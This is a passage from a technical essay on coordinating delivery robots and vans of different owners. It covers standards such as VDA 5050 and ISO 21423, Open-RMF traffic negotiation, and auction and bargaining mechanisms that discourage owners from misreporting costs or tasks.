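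The fleet manager holds all the authority in these exchanges, although they resemble agreement in that one side proposes and the other accepts or rejects. A robot whose request has been queued for ten minutes can't offer anything to move up, and robots send their planned paths to the fleet manager rather than to each other. On the J3216 scale, VDA 5050 combines orders sent to the robots with status and intentions sent back to the fleet manager.

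The standard also leaves out most of what a carrier and a supermarket would argue about. It requires the fleet manager to detect and resolve deadlocks but doesn't specify how. It also doesn't cover routing, priorities, congestion, cybersecurity, safety requirements or the division of responsibility among operators, integrators and makers. These omissions are reasonable for a factory that chooses its own fleet manager and can settle responsibilities when it buys the system.

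Two owners could use VDA 5050 directly only if one of them gave up control, because in the normal operating mode the fleet manager fully controls the robot. The carrier would have to let the supermarket's software drive its van around the yard, then let the next customer's software do the same. It would also regularly report the van's load, battery and faults to each store. Some carriers may accept this for the last fifty meters, but they would want a contract covering any damage.

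### ISO 21423 and the proposal for intent messages

The first international standard in this area, ISO 21423, appeared on October 14, 2026. According to ISO (2026), it covers communication among industrial mobile robots, their fleet managers, and other machines and software at the same site, including elevators, alarm systems and automated doors. VDA 5050 is narrower and covers only communication between a robot and its fleet manager. Based on ISO's description, two fleet managers of different makes could communicate under ISO 21423 without either taking control of the other's robots.

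The standard's limits matter more for deliveries. It applies to workplaces where the people are working-age adults and public access is restricted or not reasonably expected. It excludes public roads and consumer, medical, military and entertainment uses, and it sets no requirements for safety or navigation.

Andrew O'Shei's *ISO 21423 opens the door for multi-vendor robot fleets* (2026) describes the shared data as telemetry, status and the availability of robots for tasks. This would put ISO 21423 mostly at the level of status sharing. Its effect will also depend on how many makers adopt it. The Association for Advancing Automation, the American trade group that announced it, mentioned neither a certification scheme nor a timetable for adoption, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Une nouvelle norme ISO permet à des robots mobiles de fabricants différents* (2026). The same article says ISO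 21423's relationship to VDA 5050 and the MassRobotics standard is still unclear. China has issued its own national standard for the data interfaces of robot dispatch systems, GB/T 47864-2026. It takes effect on February 1, 2027, according to *推动机器人调度接口国标落地！优艾智合以标准定义协同范式* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 中华网 that promotes one of the companies that helped draft the standard.

A 2026 proposal would have robots share more about their intentions. Andrew Singletary of 3Laws, a company that makes safety software for robots, is developing it with Daniel Theobald, who created the MassRobotics standard. According to FOMO Daily's *Robots need better manners before they fill our shared spaces*, which draws on a TechNewsWorld report, a robot could announce that it plans to pass through a doorway, occupy a work area, finish a task, change route, yield or stay where it is. The framework would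 be voluntary and cover all types of robots, including humanoids. It describes tasks in general terms so that makers don't have to reveal how their software makes decisions.

A robot that has stopped in a corridor reports the same status whether it is about to move or will wait five minutes for a pickup. If a detour would add 40 seconds, an approaching robot should wait in the first case and turn around in the second. An intent message could let it distinguish between the two.

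Intent messages are less useful when two plans conflict. If two robots announce that they will go through the same doorway, each gets earlier warning, but they still need a rule for who goes first. If both announce that they will yield, they may both stand still. An announcement also doesn't bind the robot that sends it. A robot could announce that it will occupy a passage for ten minutes, wait for the others to take a detour and then drive through after one minute. A warehouse owner has no reason to program its own robots this way, but a competitor whose robots use the same passage might.

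### Elevators and doors

Machines of different owners already have to cooperate in buildings. The landlord usually controls the elevators and doors, while a robot may belong to a tenant, a cleaning contractor or a delivery company. If the supermarket were on the ground floor of a shopping center and its loading dock in the basement, its robot would need the landlord's elevator for every delivery.

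Singapore's Technical Reference 93, from 2021, specifies the data that robots exchange with elevators and automated doorways, so that fleets of different makes can use them. In Japan, an industry body called the Robot Friendly Facility Promotion Organization publishes interface specifications for robots that use elevators and security doors.

A robot needs more than a call button to ride an elevator safely. Its software has to request a trip between two floors and receive confirmation that a car has arrived and the doors are open. The elevator then has to hold the doors open until the robot reports that it is fully inside. At the destination, the elevator has to confirm again that the doors are open and hold them until the robot reports that it is fully out. The elevator still needs its ordinary door sensors to keep the doors from closing on the robot if the connection fails while it is in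 the doorway.

This is a narrow form of agreement, because the elevator can refuse a trip and the robot can cancel one. It is simpler than the loading bay because nobody disputes that the landlord's system decides who rides. The landlord still has to choose a priority rule for cases such as two delivery robots and a person with a stroller waiting for the same car.

Elevator makers also sell the connection as a service. Mitsubishi Electric's building subsidiary plans to start linking robots with elevators, access control and digital signs in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan in April 2027, according to *Mitsubishi Electric to launch building-robot integration service across Asian markets* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). This can save a robot owner much of the engineering, but the food delivery then also depends on the elevator company's systems working.

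### The van and the robot at the curb

Suppose roadworks close the supermarket's bay, so the van has to stop at the curb in front of the store and the robot comes out to collect the crates. Neither family of standards fully covers this handover. The warehouse formats are for workplaces, and ISO 21423 expressly excludes public roads. J3216 covers road vehicles and the people and equipment around them, but it provides definitions rather than messages the van could send.

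ISO 4448, a draft standard for mobile robots in public areas, is closer to this situation. Bern Grush of the Urban Robotics Foundation leads work on it. The World Economic Forum's *Bern Grush* profile lists grocery delivery among the uses of such robots. The foundation also contributed, with MassRobotics, the standards organization ASTM International and the American measurement institute NIST, to a report on the gap between what robots can do in public spaces and the systems that support them. The Robot Report's *Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (2026) introduced that report in April.

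The table lists the nearest equivalent in the formats above for each stage of a handover, even where that format doesn't cover handovers at the curb. For the physical transfer, the nearest equivalent is SEMI E84, the handshake used in chip factories.

| Stage | Nearest existing messages | What the van and the robot still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and identification | Identifier, maker and model in the MassRobotics setup message | Proof that the van carries the store's order and that the robot belongs to the store |
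| Slot and terms | Zone requests with expiry times in VDA 5050, under one fleet manager | Offers, prices, deposits and penalties between two companies |
| Approach | Positions and destinations (MassRobotics), possibly intent messages later | A rule for which machine goes first |
| Physical transfer | Load and unload signals in SEMI E84 | A handshake for crates between a van and a mobile robot |
| Confirmation | A robot's report to its own fleet manager that an action has finished (VDA 5050) | A receipt that both owners accept |
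| Departure | Release of the next stretch of route in VDA 5050, under one fleet manager | Terms for a late departure or a rejected crate |

The largest gaps are at the slot and terms stage and at confirmation, where the companies' interests conflict most. Retailers and carriers exchange electronic orders, delivery notices and invoices, which could supply some of the missing terms. But nothing links a delivery notice that the carrier sends the evening before to whether the robot has hold of the fourth crate. An engineer building this handover today would have to write that link for each pair of companies, which is custom work that the standards were supposed to reduce.

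### How much a common format solves

In a 2021 press release published by the trade site RoboticsTomorrow, *MassRobotics Publishes World’s First Open Source Autonomous Mobile Robot Interoperability Standards*, MassRobotics promised that robots from several makers could "integrate and work together seamlessly". O'Shei is more cautious. He expects a common format to clear bottlenecks faster than two fleet managers working blindly, but argues that coordination also needs clear rules for sharing paths and yielding. He worries that makers will use ISO 21423 only to export data and keep traffic management inside their closed platforms.

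For a site with one owner, the press release is more accurate than it may sound. Le Fil Robotique lists the current problems with mixing makes as proprietary gateways, extra integration work and dependence on a single supplier of fleet software. A common format reduces all three. The owner can then decide that loaded forklifts go before cleaning robots, and nobody on the site has a reason to oppose the decision.

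O'Shei's objection is much stronger when the machines have different owners. Suppose the van and the robot meet on a ramp wide enough for only one of them, and either could back out in two minutes. At the earlier rates of €2 a minute for the carrier and €1.50 for the store (€30 for 20 minutes), backing out would cost the carrier €4 or the store €3, so the robot should give way. Messages with positions, speeds and destinations would show both fleet managers that the ramp is blocked, but not what backing out would cost each company. Adding a field for the cost of waiting wouldn't be enough, because each company could exaggerate it, as in the bidding for the early slot.

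A standards body could still settle many such cases with a fixed rule, such as requiring vehicles entering the site to wait for those leaving it. This rule would give the right answer if the robot were entering, and would waste €1 if the van were, which is probably less than the cost of negotiating. Drivers follow rules like this at most intersections without comparing how urgent their trips are.

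Fixed rules are harder to write for public spaces, where a delivery robot may meet a wheelchair user or a robot on urgent business. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) argues that a rule under which robots always give way is too simple, because a police robot may need priority through a crowd to reach a security incident. Fixed rules also become expensive when more than a euro is at stake. If the wrong machine has to wait twenty minutes for a bay instead of two minutes on a ramp, the two fleet managers have a reason to negotiate. Open-RMF, an open-source framework for connecting fleets, already lets them negotiate over shared routes.

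## Negotiation between fleets over shared space

Open-RMF (Robotics Middleware Framework) connects robot fleets of different makes to each other and to a building's doors and elevators. Unlike the message formats above, it includes a working procedure that fleet managers use to settle which robot goes first. According to Open-RMF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, vendors have to keep their own computers running and may see sharing them with another vendor as an unacceptable liability. Each fleet therefore plans for its own robots, and the fleets exchange only their plans.

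This independence would also suit a carrier and a supermarket, but it means that each side has to take the other's plans on trust.

### From the shared schedule to a decision

Suppose the carrier's van and the store's robot both use a service corridor between the street and the loading bay. The corridor is wide enough for only one machine, and each takes 20 seconds to pass through. The van plans to enter from the street at second 0 and reach the bay at second 20. The robot should have left through the corridor earlier, but a customer blocked its aisle. It will now enter from the bay at second 4 and reach the street at second 24, so the two would meet inside the corridor at second 12.

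Open-RMF's *RMF Core Overview* and the project's answers to common questions describe how two fleets would resolve this:

1. **Schedule.** A program called a fleet adapter connects each fleet to Open-RMF and reports where its robots intend to be and when. The traffic schedule is a shared database of these intentions. Fleets planning new trips try to fit around the trips already on it.
2. **Conflict notice.** Each robot has a footprint, which is roughly the space it fills, and a larger vicinity that other robots should stay out of. If one robot's footprint is due to enter another's vicinity, the schedule software notifies both fleets. Here the notice goes out once the store's fleet adapter reports the delay.
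3. **Proposals.** Each fleet submits the route it would prefer, and each responds with routes that accommodate the other's. If the van goes first, the robot can wait until second 20, which delays it by 16 seconds. If the robot goes first, the van has to wait until second 24.
4. **Rejection.** A fleet that can't accommodate a proposal rejects it and sends back a set of routes that its robot could follow, usually 10 to 200 of them. The other fleet then looks for a new plan that fits at least one. For example, if the robot can't clear the bay end of the corridor before second 25, the carrier can propose that the van enter at second 5.
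5. **Forfeit.** A fleet gives up on a combination of plans if its software is struggling to find any solution. Another combination usually works. If every attempt fails, the robots may end up in a real deadlock. The developers expect a new negotiation to succeed at that point, because planning is easier when the robots are standing still.
6. **Decision.** A program called the judge compares the workable proposals and tells the fleets which one to follow. The system integrator, the company that sets up Open-RMF at the site, installs the judge. By default it picks the smallest total delay and treats all robots as equal. It would send the van first, for a total of 16 seconds instead of 24.

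The default judge compares delays in seconds rather than money. At the earlier rates of €2 a minute for the carrier and €1.50 for the store, it makes the right choice here, because waiting would cost the store 40 cents or the carrier 80 cents. On the ramp in the previous section, though, backing out takes either machine two minutes, so the options would tie and the judge might make the van back out, although the carrier's time costs more.

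An integrator can replace the default judge with one that gives some robots more weight. The owners would then have a reason to exaggerate how urgent their jobs are. The integrator would probably work for the supermarket, so the carrier might not trust the weights it chose.

### What a selfish owner can gain

The procedure assumes that fleets report the plans they mean to follow and reject only the proposals they can't accommodate. Several documented features let a fleet do otherwise. Each has a good use, but an owner could also use it to save its own fleet time by delaying another's.

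An engineer can make a robot "stubborn" through its fleet adapter. According to ROS's reference page *Class RobotUpdateHandle::Stubbornness*, such a robot will "always refuse to accommodate the schedule of any other agent". The page suggests using this when a person is driving the robot by remote control, since the software can't guarantee what that person will do next.

Open-RMF's *Class StubbornNegotiator* documents two refinements. A stubborn robot can list the waits it would accept, such as 5 or 10 seconds. It can also add time margins to its proposal, in effect asking other robots to keep farther away. Margins make sense for a robot that brakes slowly or carries a tall stack of crates.

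The default judge can't stop the store from making its robot stubborn just to save time. The store rejects every plan in which the van goes first, so the judge can choose only the 24-second plan. The table adds a case in which the store also demands a 10-second margin after its robot leaves the corridor.

| Behavior | Van's delay | Robot's delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fleets accommodate each other | 0 s | 16 s | 16 s |
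| Only the robot is stubborn | 24 s | 0 s | 24 s |
| The robot is stubborn and demands a 10-second margin | 34 s | 0 s | 34 s |
| Both are stubborn | No agreed plan | No agreed plan | Unlimited |

If the two machines met like this 50 times a day, stubbornness without the margin would save the store €20 and cost its carriers €40. The carriers would see the refusals but couldn't tell the reason, because a robot under remote control refuses in the same way. After a few weeks they might notice that the store's robot never waits. They could then raise their delivery fees or make their own vans stubborn too. If they made their vans stubborn, both machines would stand at the ends of an empty corridor until someone intervened.

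A margin can backfire if the robot isn't stubborn. It raises the total delay from 24 to 34 seconds in the plan where that robot goes first, which makes the judge less likely to choose that plan. If the robot is stubborn, the margin doesn't hurt the store, because the judge has no other plan to compare. The store's robot can then run up to 10 seconds late while the carrier bears the delay.

The store can get its robot sent first without the stubborn setting. The judge adds up delays from the routes each fleet proposes, so the store can offer to let the van go first but propose a very slow route for its own robot afterwards. If this route makes the robot 30 seconds late instead of 16, the judge sends the robot first, because the total delay is then only 24 seconds. The robot never has to drive the slow route, so the exaggeration is hard to prove.

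A fleet can also force a negotiation by deliberately posting a plan that conflicts with the schedule. This is meant for emergencies that the schedule can't accommodate in time, and the integrator can program the judge to favor the urgent robot. If the judge relies on the fleets to report what is urgent, an owner can gain by calling an ordinary delivery an emergency.

With the default judge, which has no priorities, forcing a conflict mainly helps a fleet that planned late. An Open-RMF maintainer explains in *Robot Stuck in "Waiting for Traffic" State Despite No Blockage*, a forum thread started by the user alex-roba, that fleets always try to fit new plans around existing ones. Suppose the robot's trip from second 4 to second 24 is already on the schedule when the carrier plans the van's. The van would normally wait 24 seconds. If the carrier posts a conflicting plan, the judge will send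 the van first and make the robot wait 16 seconds. This is better for the two companies together, but a carrier could reopen only the cases it expects to win, and the store could then never rely on a settled plan.

Finally, a fleet can join as "read only". Its robots report their status but take no instructions from Open-RMF, so every other fleet has to plan around them. This lets a site keep older vehicles that can't change their routes during a trip. Open-RMF allows at most one such fleet in a shared space, because deadlocks would be nearly impossible to avoid with two.

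The read-only fleet has an advantage because its robots never have to give way. The store could claim that status for its own robot. A large carrier might demand it as a condition of delivering, perhaps arguing reasonably that it can't let every customer's software direct its vans. Only one fleet can be read-only, so the companies would have to settle which one in a contract before any robot moved.

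Open-RMF's description of future work includes letting integrators fully customize how a fleet adapter plans and negotiates. This would help unusual robots, but it would also let an owner write a more selfish strategy than the current settings allow. A site could respond by logging every rejection and limiting stubbornness to listed situations, such as remote control.

### Failures without selfish owners

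Open-RMF's negotiations also fail when nobody is trying to gain an advantage. Users have reported many such cases on the project's forum, mostly from simulations or from sites where one operator seems to control all the robots.

*RMF Traffic occasionally fails to manage multiple robots*, written by the user jkeshav-bvignesh in June 2022, describes sending six simulated robots to the same point at once. Open-RMF had handled this several times before, but in one run two of the robots collided. The positions on the schedule also drifted from the robots' real positions.

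The maintainer, mxgrey, replied that negotiation isn't expected to work when several robots have the same destination, and that the earlier successes were mostly luck. Two robots can't both end up in the same place, so no choice of routes solves the problem. The fleet adapters had probably used so much computing power on the impossible negotiation that they stopped sending updates. When updates stop, the schedule software treats the robots as still following their last reported plans.

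The supermarket's loading bay is this kind of shared destination. If two carriers' vans set off for it at the same time, Open-RMF can negotiate their routes but can't decide which one has the right to the bay. The project has since added a reservation system. Chakravarty's *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets* explains that a robot asks for a place and, if it is taken, goes to a waiting point and joins a queue. The queue is first come, first served, so unlike a slot auction, it ignores how urgent each job is. Operators have to switch the system on, and they need at least as many parking spots as robots. ROS Index's *rmf reservation node* says that robots should never deadlock if every floor has enough spots.

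Robots can also block each other in narrow lanes. *Deconflict issue* describes a test by cwrx777 in which one robot had to leave a dead-end lane while another was coming in, and neither could get past. Mxgrey suggested marking a holding point where one robot could pull aside, or building two parallel one-way lanes. Cwrx777 replied that many buildings have no room for two robots side by side. When cwrx777 added holding points to the simulation, the robots got past each other only once.

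Giving way to another robot can also be a mistake. *Lift session issues* (cwrx777, 2024) describes a robot that had reserved an elevator and was waiting at its entrance when a negotiation made it move aside for a second robot. The second robot then waited at the entrance for the elevator, which the first robot still held but couldn't reach. A log from the same thread includes the message "BE STUBBORN" as Open-RMF summons an elevator for a robot. The stubborn setting is useful here because a robot that holds an elevator shouldn't give up its place in front of the doors.

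Mxgrey recommended using a mutex group for the elevator. A mutex group is a set of lanes and points that only one robot may use at a time. According to ROSCon's *The State of Open RMF*, other robots have to wait until the group is free, even if the negotiation would let them proceed. The supermarket could treat its corridor the same way. This would prevent the van and the robot from meeting in the middle, but someone would still have to choose which enters first.

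Software bugs can also look like bad faith. In early 2025, alex-roba showed a robot waiting about 30 seconds for another that had already arrived and parked. Mxgrey traced the problem to errors in how the software tracked robots' progress and fixed them. If the robots had belonged to different owners, a carrier whose van waited 30 seconds at an empty corridor might well have suspected the store of adding a margin.

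Performance is another limit. In the October 2025 thread *High CPU Utilization During Negotiation Phase in Open-RMF*, a user reported that a simulation worked with four robots, but with ten, the robots hit each other and then all stopped. Negotiations used the full capacity of a 16-core processor. The developers recommended one-way lanes, but the user's robots had to travel both ways on the same paths. The developers also described the current generation as a proof of concept with a narrow scope, and said they were rewriting it so that anyone could plug in a different traffic planner. In August 2026, the forum announcement for Interop SIG (2026), a meeting of the project's developers and users, still called the next generation a prototype.

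These cases suggest that a site shouldn't rely on negotiation alone for a corridor, elevator or bay that many robots need. They don't show how common such failures are, since people whose robots work have little reason to post about them.

### Conflict-Based Search as a protocol

A central program could also search for a plan that works for all the robots, while each robot keeps its own planning software. *Conflict-Based Search as a Protocol* (Veerapaneni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing algorithm, Conflict-Based Search, which normally plans for robots that all use the same planner. The researchers noticed that the central search can work with any planner that can, on request, return a new path avoiding certain places at certain times.

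Each robot therefore has to answer one type of request. The central program sends a list of constraints, and the robot's planner returns a path, the path's cost and the space the robot will fill along the way. If the planner can't find a path, it returns nothing.

In the corridor, the search first gets each planner's preferred path, without constraints. It finds the collision at second 12 and creates two branches. One bars the van from the meeting point at that time, and the other bars the robot. Only the machine with the new constraint has to plan again. If its new path leads to another collision a meter away, the search splits the branch again. It stops when it reaches a branch without collisions. The standard version always examines the branch with the least delay next, so if both planners work well and report their delays, it should find the 16-second plan in which the van goes first.

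A constraint has to cover more than one point and instant. Otherwise, a robot could satisfy it by pausing for a fraction of a second and then colliding almost immediately. In the experiments, the researchers blocked a 10 by 10 centimeter square for 2.5 seconds. Larger blocks make the search practical, but it is no longer guaranteed to find a solution if one exists.

The researchers tested the method in simulation with two to ten robots, on three realistic maps of homes or offices and two artificial maps. The robots used five very different kinds of planners, including classical search, numerical optimization and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Of the 675 test problems, 175 were easy because the robots' preferred paths didn't conflict. Conflict-Based Search solved 54% of the other 500 within two minutes.

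For comparison, the researchers let each robot follow its own path and back up when it came within 10 centimeters of a robot with higher priority. This solved only 9% of the problems with conflicts. The comparison is weak because the robots couldn't plan new routes along the way. Still, the result fits mxgrey's warning in another forum thread, tonydangct's *Suboptimal lane sharing between multiple robots*, that robots which never hit anything can still block each other in a doorway.

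The 54% is partly due to slow and unreliable planners, some of which took up to 10 seconds to respond to a single request. The reinforcement learning planner found a path in only 35% of the requests with constraints, compared with 87% to 94% for the classical search planners. Veerapaneni and colleagues expect much better results from planners that respond in under a tenth of a second, but they haven't yet tested the method on real robots.

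The method depends on honest answers, as Open-RMF does, and a selfish owner could cheat in much the same ways. If the store's planner returns nothing whenever it receives a constraint, the search drops that branch and the van has to wait, as with a stubborn robot. If the planner overstates the space the robot needs, the robot gets an extra margin. If it reports 30 seconds for waiting instead of the true 16, the standard search favors sending the robot first. Makers like the method because they don't have to reveal how their planners work, but this secrecy makes it hard to tell a deliberately false answer from the output of a poor planner.

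The protocol also covers only the trip to the bay. It requires robots with independent tasks, so it can't plan the moment when the van and the robot both hold a crate. The two companies could write a joint planner for that stage and connect it to the search as if the two machines were a single robot, but they would have to agree on the planner first.

### Making robots pay for the delays they cause

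Payments can remove the reason to exaggerate. The best-known method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Each participant reports how much each possible outcome is worth to it. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total value and charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others.

VCG is a truthful rule, meaning that no participant gains by misreporting its private information. In the corridor, waiting for the van would cost the store 40 cents, and waiting for the robot would cost the carrier 80. With honest reports, the van goes first and the carrier pays 40 cents, which is better for it than losing 80. If the store triples its figure to €1.20, the robot goes first, but the store has to pay 80 cents to avoid a wait that would cost it only 40. This leaves the store 40 cents worse off than if it had reported honestly.

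The money has to go to someone who isn't bidding. If the store ran the mechanism and kept the payments, it could report its cost of waiting as 75 cents instead of 40. The van would still go first, because 75 is less than 80, but the carrier would pay the store 35 cents more. A supermarket that owns the site, runs a robot and collects the fees is therefore a poor choice of auctioneer.

In *Negotiated Path Planning for Non-Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2022), Gautier, Lacerda and colleagues applied the idea to a very similar case, in which a large store hires one company to check its shelves with robots and another to clean its floors. Each company cares only about its own contract. A full VCG auction would require every robot to value every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially, so they let each robot bid on only a few paths, five in their experiments.

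If the auctioneer can combine these bids so that every robot reaches its goal, it charges VCG payments and stops. Otherwise it uses ordinary path-finding software to look for other plans and estimates what each robot would pay, based on the robot's bid for the most similar path. It then offers the best plan at those prices. If a robot refuses, the auctioneer lowers its estimate for that robot, ranks the plans again and makes a new offer. It continues until every robot accepts the same plan or no plans remain. If no plans remain, all the robots stay where they are.

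The researchers tested six robots on simulated supermarket maps, with 100 random trials for each of four map sizes. The auction needed its second stage in 16% to 24% of trials. It was faster than iBundle, an earlier auction method, and produced more value per robot. iBundle found no solution in 4% to 6% of trials. The comparison disadvantaged iBundle, though, because it works best when robots can value all their paths, and here they valued only five.

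Gautier and colleagues argue that refusing a fair offer in the second stage is risky, because the next plan may be worse or the robot may end up standing still. They haven't proved that robots should be honest at this stage. The risk may deter a cautious bidder, but a robot with good information about the others might still gain by holding out for a lower price.

VCG's usual guarantee that robots can't gain by lying about their costs requires software to find the best possible plan, which takes far too long with hundreds of robots. Faster software examines only some of the plans and usually uses the reported costs to choose which ones, so a robot could lie to steer the search toward plans that suit it. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that the guarantee still holds for large numbers of robots if the software picks the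 best plan from a set that the reports can't influence.

Their fastest method draws random priority orders, usually 100, before it uses any reports. For each order, it plans the robots' paths one at a time, so that each robot avoids those earlier in the order. It then picks the plan with the highest total reported value and calculates the payments from the same set of plans. For two machines in a corridor, there are only two orders to compare.

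In simulations with up to 3,000 robots, this method produced more total value than planning in a single random order, which stood in for the first-come-first-served rule that the EU uses to assign airspace to drones. An optimal planner produced even more value but couldn't solve the larger problems in time. With 1,810 robots on one map, most payments were zero or very small. The benefit depends heavily on how much the robots' costs differ, and the researchers chose those costs themselves.

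The guarantee also has limits that would matter at a loading bay. In the model, robots can wait in a private garage before they start and disappear when they arrive, but a van occupies the bay while a robot unloads it. The proof covers only one robot misreporting at a time, so a company with ten robots might still gain by coordinating their reports.

Later work has tried to make the outcomes fairer. Negotiation alone doesn't guarantee an efficient or fair result, so *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (Im, Clarke and colleagues, 2025), a study of air traffic, adds an overseer to a decentralized negotiation. The overseer uses something like a tax to steer self-interested participants.

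Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, object that Friedrich and colleagues' methods can leave some robots much worse off than others. In the corridor, the store's robot would wait at every such meeting, because its delay costs less. Anand and colleagues' mechanism keeps only the plans that pass three fairness tests, picks the one with the highest total value, and charges payments. One test limits the gap between any two robots' benefits, another requires the worst-off robot to be as well off as possible, and the third rejects a plan if switching to another would bring larger percentage gains than losses.

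Anand and colleagues state that this mechanism is truthful even though each robot's cost per step is private. But the fairness tests use those costs, so a robot that exaggerates its cost looks worse off than it is. This could change which plans count as fair and leave more of the plans that favor that robot. Friedrich and colleagues' condition rules out this kind of influence, so the mechanism seems to be truthful only if the set of fair plans is fixed before the robots report their costs.

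## Trading deliveries and lying about the workload

Fleets can also save time by trading deliveries. If two carriers load at the same depot and send vans down the same road, either van could take the other's parcels at little extra cost. To find such trades, each carrier must disclose its deliveries, and it may gain by giving a false list.

Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein worked on this problem from 1989 and collected their results in *Rules of Encounter* (1994). They imagined representatives of several companies meeting to choose a protocol, with each company then programming its own machine as it likes. They looked for truthful protocols, under which a machine gains nothing by lying. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) sets out the full theory for two machines.

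### Tasks, deals and gains

In a task-oriented domain, each machine has a list of tasks that it could complete alone without interfering with the other machine. A cost function c gives the cost of completing any list. The empty list has zero cost, and adding a task never lowers the cost. Each machine has access to the cost function but not to the other's list.

Suppose two vans from different carriers are at one depot. Each van has one parcel for stop A, a 6 km round trip, and one for stop B, a 2 km round trip on a separate road. The distances are then c(A) = 6, c(B) = 2 and c(A and B) = 8. Extra parcels for the same stop add no distance.

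A deal divides all the tasks between the two vans. A van's gain is the distance it would drive for its original list minus the distance it drives for the list it ends up with. Without a deal, each van drives 8 km and gains nothing.

| Deal | Van 1 drives | Van 2 drives | Gains | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van 1 to A, van 2 to B | 6 km | 2 km | 2 and 6 | 12 |
| Van 1 to B, van 2 to A | 2 km | 6 km | 6 and 2 | 12 |
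| Van 1 to both | 8 km | 0 km | 0 and 8 | 0 |
| Van 2 to both | 0 km | 8 km | 8 and 0 | 0 |

All four deals save 8 km in total, so total savings can't be used to choose between them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's rule picks the deal with the largest product of gains, which favors deals that give both sides something. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that only this rule meets a short list of fairness conditions, such as treating identical parties alike and giving the same answer in miles as in kilometers. However, his proof assumes a continuous range of deals, which isn't available when parcels can't be split.

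Here two deals tie at 12, so the vans toss a coin. Each van saves either 2 km or 6 km, an average of 4 km.

### Hiding a parcel

Now suppose van 1's software declares only the parcel for A. Its declared list requires 6 km of driving, while van 2's accurate list still requires 8 km.

- If van 1 goes to B and van 2 to A, the declared gains are 6 − 2 = 4 and 8 − 6 = 2, with a product of 8.
- If van 1 goes to A and van 2 to B, the declared gains are 6 − 6 = 0 and 8 − 2 = 6, with a product of 0.
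- If van 2 goes to both, the declared gains are 6 and 0, again with a product of 0.

The rule therefore sends van 1 to B, where it also drops off the hidden parcel. Van 1 actually drives 2 km instead of 8 km, so it saves 6 km, while van 2 saves only 2 km.

The lie works because it makes van 1 appear to gain no more from giving in than from letting the talks fail. In one protocol that leads to the product rule's answer, both machines make offers at the same time. In each round, each machine either repeats its last offer or asks for less, and the talks fail if neither gives way. The machine that would lose the smaller share of its gain by accepting the other's offer should concede. With honest lists, each van would lose two thirds of its gain by going to A instead of B (saving 2 km instead of 6), so neither is in a stronger position. After the lie, van 1 would apparently lose its entire gain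 by going to A, so van 2 concedes.

A weighted lottery can remove the temptation. Instead of dividing the stops, the vans draw lots for which of them does everything. Let a and b be the costs of the two declared lists and c the cost of doing all the declared tasks. The product of expected gains is largest when van 1 does everything with probability

p = (c + a − b) / 2c.

With honest lists, p = (8 + 8 − 8) / 16 = 1/2. Each van drives 8 km half the time, so on average it drives 4 km and saves 4 km.

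If van 1 hides its B parcel, p = (8 + 6 − 8) / 16 = 3/8. Three times in eight, van 1 drives the full 8 km. The other five times, it has no declared work left but must still deliver the hidden parcel, which takes 2 km. On average it drives 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 3 + 1.25 = 4.25 km, so it saves 3.75 km instead of 4.

The lottery has to assign all the deliveries to one van, or lying can still be worthwhile. Suppose the vans instead draw lots for who goes to A and who to B. If van 1 hides its B parcel, the product rule gives it a 3/4 chance of going to B and a 1/4 chance of going to A. It then drives 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 8 = 3.5 km on average and saves 4.5 km, so it again gains by lying.

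| Rule | Van 1 saves if honest | Van 1 saves if it hides the parcel | Van 2 saves if van 1 hides the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed division of stops, coin toss for ties | 4 km | 6 km | 2 km |
| Lottery for who goes to which stop | 4 km | 4.5 km | 3 km |
| Lottery for who does everything | 4 km | 3.75 km | 3 km |

The lottery partly replaces the money used in the auctions for paths, because it lets the vans divide the gain equally without paying each other. But it is awkward to use for real deliveries. The theory assumes that a van can carry any number of parcels and that nothing is urgent. In practice, a van full of chilled food may have no room for another carrier's crates, and one van takes longer to reach both stops than two vans take to reach one each. The carriers also need a lottery that neither can rig.

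A carrier may also hide a parcel for the innocent reason that its delivery list would show a competitor where its customers are. Keeping a customer may be worth more than the few kilometers of driving a trade would save.

### Inventing parcels

A machine can also make up tasks. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish between phantom tasks, which the machine couldn't produce if asked, and decoy tasks, which it could. A phantom parcel exists only in the software, whereas the carrier can create a decoy by putting a label on an empty box.

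Suppose van 1 falsely claims to have a parcel for stop C, which is past B on the same road and a 10 km round trip away. Van 2 won't accept B and C together, because it would have to drive 10 km instead of its original 8. The rule therefore sends van 2 to A and van 1 to B and C. Van 1 drives to B, turns around and saves 6 km. Van 2's owner can't easily tell that nobody went on to C.

This lie leaves van 1 worse off if a lottery decides which van makes all the deliveries. Van 1's declared list now takes 16 km, so the formula gives it a 3/4 chance of doing all the work. When it does, it really drives 8 km, which averages out to 6 km over all cases, so it saves 2 km instead of 4. In the other quarter of cases, van 2 does all the work, and van 1 has to hand over a parcel that doesn't exist.

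Decoys are harder to prevent. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, the first machine's own round is 6 km, the second's is 4 km, and one machine could do both in 7 km. If both list their deliveries honestly and a lottery assigns all of them to one machine, each saves 1.5 km on average. The first machine then adds a decoy for an address that it already passes. Its own round stays at 6 km, but the combined round appears to grow to 9 km because the 7 km route doesn't pass that address. The lottery now gives the first machine an 11/18 chance of doing everything, in which case it skips the decoy and drives 7 km. It saves 6 − 11/18 × 7 ≈ 1.72 km on average, while the second machine saves only 0.5 km.

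Whether such lies can pay depends on the cost function. Zlotkin and Rosenschein define three increasingly narrow classes:

- **Subadditive:** doing two lists together never costs more than doing them separately. This holds for vans that return to the depot. It can fail if they don't have to return, because two stops 1 km away in opposite directions then cost 1 km each but 3 km together.
- **Concave:** extra tasks never add more to a long list than to a shorter list contained in it. This holds for deliveries on roads without loops.
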